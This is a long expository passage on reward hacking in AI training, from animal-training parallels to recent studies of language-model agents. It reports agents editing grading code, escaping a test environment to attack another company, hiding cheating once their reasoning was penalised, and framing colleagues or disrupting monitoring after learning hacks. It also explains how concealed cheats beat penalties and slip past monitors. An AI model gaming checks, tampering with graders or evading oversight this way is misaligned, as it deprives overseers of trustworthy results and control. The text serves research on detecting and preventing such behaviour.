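Many psychologists reply that the examples refine conditioning theory rather than refute it. The raccoon got food shortly after handling a coin, so the coin came to signal food, and the raccoon treated it the way raccoons treat food. If Lewon and Domjan are right that instrumental learning never occurs without Pavlovian learning, every trainer who uses food risks getting the same kind of behaviour.

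This reply explains why the pigs got worse when they were hungrier. Food was then worth more to them, so the bonus should have grown. The reply also explains why the trouble often appeared late, after the coin or ball had come before food many times. Accidental reinforcement does not explain the chickens' first pecks at the ball or a pigeon's first peck at the key.

But the reply also requires giving up much of what the Brelands attacked. The results from Garcia and Koelling's rats and Shettleworth's hamsters contradict the assumption that all responses and cues are equally trainable. Staddon and Simmelhag proposed a theory with one set of principles for the behaviour a situation produces before any reward, and another for how reward then selects among that behaviour. They argued that it could accommodate instinctive drift and autoshaping. Timberlake (2001) likewise considers how to combine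 general laws of learning with the study of how each species lives.

The revised theory also explains misbehaviour better than it predicts it. A model whose Pavlovian weight can vary from bird to bird fits both the pigeons that kept pecking and the ones that stopped, so neither result could have counted against it. Even a trainer who knew every animal's Pavlovian weight in advance could predict only that a raccoon and a pig would each do something to the coin. To predict that the raccoon would rub it and the pig would push it with its snout, the trainer would need to have watched raccoons and pigs eat.

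## Finding and reducing reward hacking

In reward hacking, a system collects its reward without producing the result the trainer intended. A raccoon that rubs its coins together instead of dropping them in the box has the opposite problem, since it loses food by doing so.

### What counts as a hack

Skalse and colleagues proposed a formal definition in 2022. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, summarise it as training on an imperfect score that lowers performance by the true standard. Let r̃ be the score that the grader gives and r* the value of the result to the trainer. Training from policy π to policy π′ then hacks the reward if

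average r̃ under π′ > average r̃ under π, but average r* under π′ < average r* under π

This excludes some cases that most people would call hacking. Suppose we train the citation model with the faulty grader that passes every invented citation naming a real journal. With a very small KL penalty, the model ends up giving about 17 percent honest answers and 83 percent invented citations of this kind, and its score rises from 0.06 to 1. If the trainer cares only about the share of honest answers, true performance has also risen, from 1 percent to 17, so this doesn't count as a hack.

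But people are more likely to believe an invention that names a real journal. Suppose an honest answer is worth 1, an invention that names a real journal −1, and any other invention −0.5. True performance then falls from −0.51 to −0.66, so the same training run counts as reward hacking. To apply the formal definition, the trainer therefore has to decide how bad each kind of failure is.

Researchers who test finished models usually judge single attempts instead. *OWE-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark of long engineering tasks for agents, which are models that act through software, for example by running commands and editing files. It counts an exploit attempt when an agent's commands show it pursuing the score without doing the intended work. By a standard like this, every fabrication that names a real journal to get past the grader is a hack, whatever happens to the average.

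### How a score comes apart from the aim

Sometimes the measure leaves out part of what the trainer wants. In the classic example, described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, and it never finished the race. The grader counted the points correctly, but the points didn't measure what the trainers cared about.

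A more recent task from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has the same weakness. The agent has to make a training script run faster. According to BlueDot Impact, which reproduced the task, the score depends on the script's running time and is valid only if the resulting weights are close enough to a reference model's. An agent can score well by copying the reference weights instead of training the model.

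In other cases the measure is sound but the grader makes mistakes that a system can learn to trigger. Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes an experiment with multiple-choice questions in which some prompts mentioned that a Stanford professor believed the answer was A. The grader rewarded A on those questions even when it was wrong. Models learned to choose A and to write an argument for it without mentioning the professor. Animals can do this kind of thing too. One of the budgerigars that earned food for varying their calls met the requirement by pecking the wall, presumably because the noise registered as a new call.

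An agent with access to files and commands may also be able to alter the scoring process. In *OWE-Bench*, a model called Inkling edited the program that collected its changes for grading, to hide changes outside the permitted folders. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers reached impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup.

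The right fix for reward hacking depends on its cause. The boat's points counter worked, so protecting it would not have helped. Preventing Inkling's edit required a copy of the collecting program that Inkling couldn't change; better tests would not have stopped it.

Wang and colleagues explain all these cases by arguing that hacking is an inevitable consequence of compressing many things the trainer cares about into one score. Very different behaviours can then get the same score, as when a grader can't tell a valid proof from a fabricated argument. Training favours whichever behaviour the model can produce more easily.

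It seems too strong to call reward hacking inevitable. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how hacking develops. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to hack by training them with reward. They suspect that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry a hack over from one coding problem to another. GPT-OSS models carried hacks over much more readily, at least after training on examples.

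### When cheating pays

Suppose an agent can solve a hard task honestly 10 percent of the time. It can also cheat, and the grader catches 30 percent of cheats and passes the rest. A pass scores 1. If a caught cheat scores 0, the same as an honest failure, the average scores are

- Honest attempt: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1
- Cheat: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

so cheating pays seven times as much. If the trainer instead subtracts a penalty c for a caught cheat, cheating averages 0.7 − 0.3c. That equals 0.1 when c is 2, so any penalty above 2 makes honesty pay better.

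In general, if the honest success rate is p and the grader catches a share q of cheats, the penalty has to exceed

(1 − q − p) / q

| Cheats caught | Task impossible to solve honestly | Honest success rate of 10% | Honest success rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 0 | None needed |
| 50% | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.33 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| 1% | 99 | 89 | 49 |

The incentive to hack the reward is greatest on tasks that the agent can hardly ever solve. The penalty for hacking also has to grow very quickly as detection gets worse.

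The agent can learn to cheat without working any of this out. If it cheats in 1 percent of its attempts at the start, the average score is 0.106. The average advantage is then +0.594 for a cheat and −0.006 for an honest attempt, so the usual updates make cheating more common.

Large penalties are risky because graders also flag some honest attempts as cheating. If the grader wrongly flags 5 percent of honest attempts, the penalty has to exceed 2.42 instead of 2, and at 2.42 an honest attempt earns −0.026 on average. An agent that could score 0 by declining the task would do better to decline.

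The trainer could instead give partial credit for admitting failure. If an honest admission scores s, an honest attempt averages 0.1 + 0.9s. With no penalty for cheating, this beats cheating once s is above 0.67. But an agent that gives up immediately also gets s, so trying first adds only 0.1 × (1 − s), or 0.03 points when s is 0.67. Combining partial credit with a penalty works better. With a penalty of 1, cheating averages 0.4, so s only has to be above 0.33, and trying first adds twice as much.

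### The scoring of OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined how the test was scored. According to the Romanian news site Financiarul, which relays a Fortune article of October 2026, they found that an agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing grade whether it admitted it or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this scoring probably contributed to the agents' behaviour.

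This is the case above with c at 0, where a cheat is worth more than an admission if it has any chance of succeeding. The arithmetic also predicts that agents will cheat mostly on the hardest tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board were among the hardest 22 percent. This is consistent with the prediction, but agents would have more to discuss about hard tasks even if none of them cheated.

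Other evidence complicates the explanation. *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*, by Doan and Anderson, reports that the makers of ExploitGym expected models to look for shortcuts and built in a way to detect them. But the newsletter EHO Musings quotes a passage, apparently from OpenAI, saying that the company's internal grader didn't check whether an agent had used the proper solution. The agents went to great lengths to get past a check that didn't exist, and their efforts did not improve their scores.

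If so, the scores the agents received in July could not have taught them to take those extra steps. Knox's point could still apply if they acquired the habit in earlier training that scored failures the same way, or if they reasoned about how they expected the grader to work.

It is also unclear whether the July scores changed the agents. The programmer Willison (2026) infers that the agents were being trained when the attack happened, because OpenAI's timeline mentions a training run and a reward signal. Training makes an agent more likely to cheat again after a successful cheat, while an ordinary evaluation only records the score.

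### How often current models hack

The broadest recent comparison comes from Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company that launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. The tracker's reward-hacking test measures how far models exploit weaknesses in objectives or evaluation criteria to get a good outcome without completing the intended task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

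| Model | Developer | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, though Grok and Gemini did worse. Gray Swan's own announcement gives a range of 0.7 to 9.5 percent for the best models and lists a slightly different set, so the two accounts may be based on different versions of the results.

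Small differences in the table mean little. If one scenario went from never producing a hack to always producing one, a model's rate would rise by 4 points, which is more than the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The gap between these three models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large for one scenario to explain. Gray Swan sells its services to AI companies, but it pays for its public tests itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy.

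A model can also have a low rate in the table because it recognised the test and behaved better than it otherwise would. Financiarul reports that the evaluation organisation Apollo Research examined GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the best-scoring model, and that Astra's written reasoning identified the situation as an evaluation in roughly 41 to 51 percent of cases.

Other tests give very different rates. *OWE-Bench* found exploit attempts in only 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3 percent, across fourteen models. Its agents couldn't see how they would be graded, which made cheating harder to plan. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers ten kinds of task, concludes that current agents often cheat, and that the rate depends on how the task is worded, which tools the agent may use, how the grader behaves, and which software connects the model to its tools. A trainer therefore can't assume that a model's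 hack rate in one test will be the same in a different training environment.

### Signs in a training run

During training, hacking can look like success. In the earlier example, with 10 percent honest success and 30 percent of cheats caught, the figures change like this as cheating spreads and before the trainer adds any penalty:

| Attempts that cheat | Training score | Attempts that solve the task honestly | Attempts flagged as cheats |
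|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11 | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.16 | 9% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.40 | 5% | 15% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1% | 27% |

The score rises sixfold while real performance falls by 90%. A trainer who tracks only the score would think the run was going very well, so the most useful check is a separate measure of quality, such as the librarian's verdicts on the citation model's sources.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 maths problems with a loophole in the prompts. They then tested it on other problems without the loophole. The training score reached about 0.9 within about 50 steps, but the score without the loophole peaked at about 0.5, then fell to 0.19 after one pass through the training problems and to 0 after two.

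Sudden jumps in the score are another warning sign, and the update rule helps explain them. Suppose a single weight sets the probability of cheating. With REINFORCE and the same gap of 0.6 between the average scores of cheating and honest attempts, the probability rises about 640 times as fast per attempt when the model cheats half the time as when it cheats 1 percent of the time. Cheating can therefore stay rare for much of a run and then take over quickly. Honest learning can speed up in the same way, so a jump is a reason to read the model's attempts but doesn't prove cheating.

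METR found many of its cases by looking for abnormally high scores. Impossible tasks make hacks easier to find, because any pass must be a hack or an error in the grader. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) used such tasks. Its tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by violating the specification. A trainer can also plant obvious loopholes in ordinary tasks to detect hacking. If a model exploits 2 percent of the planted loopholes it meets, it must meet about 149 of them for a 95 percent chance of at least one exploit.

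Reading what a model did, and the reasoning it wrote beforehand, is much more useful than asking it whether it would cheat. The models METR caught cheating rejected cheating when asked about it, and showed that they knew their behaviour wasn't what users wanted. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), models often stated very plainly that they planned to subvert a task, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and a second model could flag these statements.

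A model's reasoning can describe a reward hack without admitting that it is one. Thaman (2026) tested 13 models in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby data. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that 72 percent of the hacks came with an explicit rationale, and that models often presented exploits as legitimate problem-solving. A monitor that searches only for words such as "hack" would miss many of these exploits.

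METR found that automated reviewers also produce frequent false alarms. Suppose 38 of 2,912 attempts are hacks, as in *OWE-Bench*, and a reviewer catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It flags about 34 hacks and 144 honest attempts, so four in five flags are wrong. The reviewer is still useful if people then read the 178 flagged attempts instead of all 2,912. In *OWE-Bench*, language models similarly read every trial and people checked each finding that counted. Automatically subtracting points for every flag would be much riskier.

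### Repairing tasks and hiding the tests

Repairing a task removes the reward for a hack. Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying it has patched the vast majority of the hacks it has observed, though it admits that some can still slip through. That claim doesn't cover unobserved hacks.

The number of tasks makes reward hacking harder to find. According to Financiarul, companies run tens of thousands of training exercises at once and rely on other AI models to set up and monitor them. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune that checking every scenario for unintended solutions has become harder and more laborious as reward training has grown. A trainer with limited time should start with the tasks whose scores look wrong.

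Grading in a separate place can prevent tampering even when nobody has foreseen the specific trick. The *OWE-Bench* grader uses its own clean copy of the source code and checking programs, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. A model called Argon wrote special shortcuts for the functions in the public tests, but these did not work on the grader's hidden checks. Another model, Sol, tried and failed to recover hidden answers by guessing the random seeds that generated them.

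Despite these measures, eight of the 38 exploit attempts earned some reward before the researchers set their scores to zero. The correction lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points, too little to affect the rankings. But even eight rewarded exploits could matter in training.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found less benefit from hidden tests. It used programming problems on which agents could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files. It checked three detection methods against human review: hidden tests, a language model judge, and a program that detected edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, while hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

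The two results are compatible because they concern different uses of hidden tests. Trainers can use hidden tests to withhold reward from code that works only on the public examples, as happened with Argon. The tests are less reliable for identifying cheating, and therefore for deciding when to punish it. An honest program can fail a hidden test because of an ordinary bug, and an agent that edits the test files may also have written a correct program.

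Using several kinds of grader helps if they make different mistakes. If two independent checks each catch 30 percent of cheats, together they catch 51 percent, which lowers the penalty needed in the original example from 2 to about 0.76. If both miss the same cheats, they still catch only 30 percent. Wang and colleagues warn that graders and models that adapt to each other during training can develop shared blind spots. A program and a librarian are therefore likely to work better together than two judges built from similar language models.

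### Penalties and concealment

The penalty calculation assumed that the grader catches every kind of cheat equally often, but some cheats are easier to spot. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and cheats in 100 of them. In 40 of those it cheats openly, for instance with a code comment that explains the trick, and the grader catches 60 percent. In the other 60 it leaves no such trace, and the grader catches 10 percent. Overall, the grader catches 30 of the 100 cheats, as before.

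The trainer calculates that the penalty must exceed 2 and sets it at 3 to be safe. The average scores are now

- Honest attempt: 0.1
- Open cheat: 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4
- Concealed cheat: 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6

The penalty brings the average cheat's score down to −0.2, but a concealed cheat still averages six times the score of an honest attempt, so training replaces open cheats with concealed ones. If the agent eventually makes 200 concealed cheats per 1,000 attempts, cheating has doubled, but the grader flags only 20 attempts instead of 30. At a detection rate of 10 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 8 to make a concealed cheat score less, on average, than an honest attempt.

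In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, researchers penalised models for writing about an intention to cheat. Most of the cheating continued, but the models stopped revealing the intention. The penalty acted directly on the written reasoning, so a model could avoid it by leaving out the incriminating sentence. OpenAI therefore recommends against strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, because the reasoning is more useful for monitoring if the model has no incentive to disguise it.

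Models can conceal cheating even without a penalty of that kind. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* examined 467 episodes in which agents cheated on tests that contradicted the specification. The agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97 percent of the episodes, and in 35 percent it considered whether anyone would catch the cheat. Only 27 percent ended with a clear explanation to the user, so a trainer who read only the final messages would have missed most of the cheating.

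Warnings seem to have limited effect once training has established a hack. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that could exploit a hint planted in its prompt. After reward training aimed at its capabilities, the model still used the hint some of the time, despite increasingly emphatic instructions not to. The researchers also stated in the prompt what percentage of responses would have to be checked. This had some effect, but the model kept using the hint even when the stated rate made discovery almost certain. Only the prompt changed, so the experiment didn't test a penalty applied during training. It does suggest that a model may not respond to the odds of being caught as a calculation of expected penalties assumes, and that a trainer shouldn't rely on a threat to undo what earlier rewards taught.

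Siegel and Turpin instead train models to admit their shortcuts. Before reward training, they taught a model to state when a cue such as the professor's opinion was influencing its answer. This did not make hacks rarer, because the model still learned to exploit the cues, as the others did. But it made hacks easier to find, because the model almost always mentioned the cues, while ordinary models usually did not.

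The success of asking a model to admit its shortcuts probably depends on how the trainer uses the admissions. If the model loses a point for every shortcut it admits, it scores higher by not admitting them, and further training could remove the habit of admitting them. The trainer would do better to keep admissions out of the score and use them to find tasks that need repair. Once the trainer has fixed a task, the shortcut no longer earns reward, whether or not the model admits to it.

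### Restricting the updates

A trainer can also limit how the model changes, which makes it less likely to learn a hack even when the score is faulty. Deng and colleagues included a KL penalty, but with a β of 0.001 it was far too weak to prevent hacking when a successful answer scored 1.

They tried restricting the direction of the updates instead. They first trained the model briefly on clean examples and recorded how each weight matrix changed. They then used singular value decomposition to break each change into separate directions ranked by size, and kept the largest 1, 5 or 10. During reward training, they removed the part of every update that lay outside these directions, and gave more weight to the directions that had mattered most in the clean training.

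The idea came from comparing a training run that hacked its reward with one that didn't. In the clean run, the main directions of change at steps 20 and 80 had a similarity of around 0.8, where 1 means identical. In the run that hacked, the average similarity was about 0.2 lower, and in some parts of the network it fell below 0.1.

The figures below are scores on problems without the loophole.

| Method | Highest score | After one pass | After two passes |
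|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Method that favours stable solutions (SAM) | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Updates restricted to 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Updates restricted to 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Updates restricted to 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The restriction hardly raised the best score, but it kept the model near that score after the other methods had collapsed. The penalty on large gradients, which had worked better than a KL penalty in earlier experiments with reward models, only delayed the collapse here, perhaps because the loophole was easy to find and reliably produced reward. The model could therefore learn to exploit it through many small updates as well as through a few large ones.

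Deng and colleagues present this as a preliminary study, and it covers one small model and one kind of loophole. They also say that fewer directions give more protection but leave the model less room to learn anything new. With a single direction, the training score stayed below the level that indicates hacking for 400 steps, and with 5 or 10 directions they report no hacking up to step 200.

The method also needs examples that the trainer knows are clean. For the citation model, these could be a few hundred answers whose sources the librarian has checked. If the examples included invented citations that named real journals, the restriction would treat the direction that leads to those citations as safe.

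## Testing what the system learned beyond the rewarded cases

Even a perfect grader can only score the attempts it is given. In Garcia and Koelling's experiment, the rats could have associated their illness with the taste, the light or the click, and only separate tests afterwards showed which association they had learned.

The citation model can have the same problem. Suppose every training request is about medicine, and the trainer attaches a catalogue extract to every request that has a real source and to no others. After training, the model answers honestly 99 percent of the time. It may have learned to admit when it can't verify a source, or it may have learned to say so whenever no extract is attached, or to be careful only about medicine. These rules all earn the same score in training, but the model's answer to a historian who attaches the wrong extract would depend on which rule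 it learned.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game that later became the standard example of this problem. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right while avoiding deadly obstacles. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin, so the reward matches what the designers want.

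Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a correct reward isn't enough:

1. They trained a program on levels with the coin in its usual place, until it could reliably dodge its way to the end.
2. They moved the coin to a random place that the program could reach.
3. The program generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

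Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The program kept its abilities in the new levels but used them to pursue something other than what the trainer had rewarded. They counted it separately from failures of ability, in which the character dies or gets stuck.

More training on the original levels wouldn't have helped, because seeking the coin and running to the end produce the same moves there, and so the same rewards and updates. The program probably learned to run to the end because moving right is useful throughout a level, while the coin matters only in the last moments.

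Varying the training levels helps. Langosco and colleagues trained further programs with the coin placed at random in some of the levels, and goal misgeneralisation became rarer as the share of those levels grew. If the coin moves in only 1 level in 50, a program that runs to the end might still touch half of the moved coins by accident. It would then collect 99 percent as many coins as a program that seeks them, so the reward would barely favour seeking the coin. But the training levels don't need to include every possible coin position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), coins spread evenly over the last 20 percent of each training level were enough for the program to find coins anywhere in the test levels.

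Accidental successes also make test scores hard to interpret. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained on 100,000 ordinary levels got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, while a baseline program got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

The CoinRun program didn't learn to pursue the coin or reward, since either goal would have led it to look for the coin. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that systems trained with reward usually won't learn to pursue it. In the update rule, reward only determines how strongly to reinforce the computation that produced the attempt. Rewarding a robot for picking up rubbish therefore strengthens its routines for recognising rubbish, seeking it and putting it away, without necessarily making the robot want reward.

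Turner concludes that trained agents will not come to value reward for its own sake above everything else, and that trainers should think of reward as a tool that shapes the agent rather than as a measure of how good each outcome is.

The main reply is that the update rule can strengthen a computation about reward. Suppose a trainer uses 1,000 kinds of task with different graders. A habit that suits one task is useless in most others, but working out what the grader rewards and producing it raises the score in nearly all of them. A model that can do this will earn reward for it throughout training. Critics add that some programs explicitly plan to maximise a reward function, so reward is their goal. Turner's mechanism allows for the case with many graders, so the disagreement is largely about how often training has this effect.

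Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to measure it. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing Python called a list comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses the preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers calculate

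grader gap = share of comprehensions when graders prefer them − share when graders prefer loops

If the shares were 70 and 40 percent, the gap would be 30 points. The gap would be negative for a model whose answers sided with the leadership. With only one copy, comprehensions could increase just because the documents had mentioned them often.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of a model from a capabilities-focused OpenAI o3 training run with no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Honesty also came to depend on the grader. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on which behaviour the documents had described as rewarded, much more than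 it did for the early version.

This means a trainer can't assume that a model will be indifferent to reward. The citation model, for example, might have learned to admit ignorance only when it expects a grader to want that. The finding doesn't refute Turner's claim as he stated it, because the measurement doesn't show whether a model values a grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it for some other purpose.

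### When a learned hack spreads

If a model learns a bad rule from a flawed reward, the rule may affect its behaviour far beyond the training tasks. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes a severe case that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The company gave a model hints about reward hacks and trained it on real coding environments. When the model learned to hack, it also began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors and sabotage research. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment.

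In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce emergent misalignment from reward hacking at the UK AI Security Institute, using models that anyone can download. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. They trained the models on programming problems with three loopholes, including a command that ends the program before the tests can fail.

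The models learned about the loopholes either from a description in the prompt, accompanied by an explicit request not to exploit them, or from earlier training on about 70,000 invented documents that described them. With the description in the prompt, all four models learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

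Golechha and colleagues then ran six tests of wider misbehaviour. In one, the model could frame a colleague for a compliance violation to gain more influence, and in another it could disrupt a system meant to monitor the model. These results are for runs without a KL penalty. The rows with hints in the prompt come from a selection of the worst runs, while the rows with documents cover every run that learned to hack.

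| Model and source of hints | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 18% | 1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 4% | 18% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 27% | 7% | 6.4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

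The averages hide large differences between tests. One model framed its colleague in 65 percent of trials, but its average misbehaviour rate was only 12.8 percent because it did almost nothing wrong in the other tests.

To see how much of this came from hacking, Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models with the loopholes closed. With hints in the prompt, most models that had learned to hack behaved worse than their comparison models in the two tests in the table, though GPT-OSS 120B was barely worse. With documents instead of hints, Olmo 32B was clearly worse than its comparison model. Olmo 7B misbehaved at high rates, but the result was less certain because its comparison model had also drifted towards misbehaviour. The documents alone raised the average for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before either had earned any reward.

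Because of a configuration mistake, another set of runs combined the documents with the hints in the prompt. Every model learned to hack. Three of them misbehaved significantly more often on average, but GPT-OSS 120B misbehaved significantly less. Reward hacking seems able to cause wider misbehaviour in open models, but not reliably.

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic described a more contained result. They reportedly trained a version of Claude Opus on the most flawed environments they could find, and it cheated readily. On tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it reportedly behaved no worse than the ordinary Opus, refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and putting a grader in plain view.

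The misconduct was apparently tied to grading more than to any subject. A tester who never mentioned grading would have missed it, and one who always did would have overestimated the danger to ordinary users. Such cues can also reduce misconduct. When Golechha and colleagues told a reward-hacking Olmo 32B that it was under evaluation, it misbehaved less, even compared with when they told it to behave well. They tested only two models and the differences were small, but both results make sense if a cue leads the model to do whatever it predicts that grader will reward.

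A behaviour can also depend on the format of the request. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a GPT-OSS 20B model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised it for answering the plain versions. In 60 training steps, its rate of harmful answers to new requests in the maths format rose from 8 to 82 percent. The rate also rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, which it hadn't trained on, but barely for plain requests or ones rewritten as scenes in a story. The penalty explains why the plain requests stayed safe, but a flawed set of training tasks could produce a similar split by accident, and a safety test of only plain requests would then miss the harmful behaviour.

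### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting tries to stop a hack from spreading without stopping the hack itself. During training, the trainer adds an instruction that permits the hack, and later removes it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives the wording of several versions. One explains that the training is meant to find weaknesses in the environments and adds, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity". Another, with the opposite purpose, warns that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks.

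Permission helps even though the model performs the same hacks for the same rewards. The usual explanation is that rewarding a forbidden hack also strengthens rule-breaking, while rewarding an invited one strengthens something closer to following instructions. Earlier experiments with insecure code fit this explanation. Models trained to slip insecure code into their answers became harmful in unrelated conversations, but models trained to write it for a user's security class did not.

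Anthropic's 2025 study found that inoculation prompts prevented the wider misbehaviour even though the model still learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit. They trained Olmo 7B six times, once with each of five versions of the prompt and once without a prompt. The model learned to hack in every run, and did so soonest when it was prompted to hack. One run per version is very little evidence, and a KL penalty may have kept misbehaviour low in all six runs.

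Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested inoculation with more repetition, running each version of the training five times. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were incorrect, so the model could pass them only by cheating. Inoculated models learned to hack but scored about the same on tests of wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to hack. Models that learned to hack without inoculation scored clearly worse.

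Only someone who controls a model's training can use an inoculation prompt. Jose and Stastny therefore asked whether a model could learn the belief conveyed by the prompt beforehand and stay protected when somebody else trained it. They trained the model on about 56,000 documents they had written, which presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to accept this view, as it spoke well of reward hacking, defended the view in debates and approved of its own hacked solutions.

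After the same reward training, the models that had read the documents misbehaved more than the models that learned to hack without them. Their scores, where higher is worse, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual one gives a difference this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. The models with documents started hacking sooner, but they didn't get more training in it, because the updates stop once every answer in a group succeeds.

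In other circumstances, documents can affect what a model learns from hacking. In a further experiment, Jose and Stastny wrote 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model that read them and then learned to hack gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions, while learning to hack without reading them had no such effect. They conclude that documents can create a new association but, at this scale, can't override the one models already have between hacking and bad behaviour. They suspect that their 56,000 documents strengthened it. They tested only one model in one environment, and an AI company could use far more text.

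The experiment also shows that interviewing a model can mislead its trainer. A trainer who asked this model what it thought of reward hacking would have got consistently reassuring answers and made the wrong prediction about the next stage of training.

### Rewarding good conduct in a small part of training

Good conduct can also spread beyond the rewarded cases. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) built a set of artificial conversations around 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, and each had criteria for grading the answer.

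In one of their examples, which is close to the citation problem, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier and asks whether it exists. To answer well, the assistant has to withdraw the claim, invent nothing to replace it, and offer only statements the user can check.

One model's reward training consisted of 5 percent trait conversations and 95 percent ordinary tasks. A baseline model used the same amount of computation but trained only on ordinary tasks. On new conversations about seven of the traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average and the baseline scored 0.406. Jagadeesh and colleagues also compared the models on 53 other evaluations, some public and some internal to OpenAI, on subjects such as deception, reward hacking and medical advice. They trained three variants to find out what caused the improvement.

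| Training in the 5 percent | Compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| All 12 domains | Better on 44 of 53 evaluations, by 9.1 points on average over all 53 |
| All domains except health and science | Similar gains on health and mental health evaluations |
| Health only | Better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average over all 19 |
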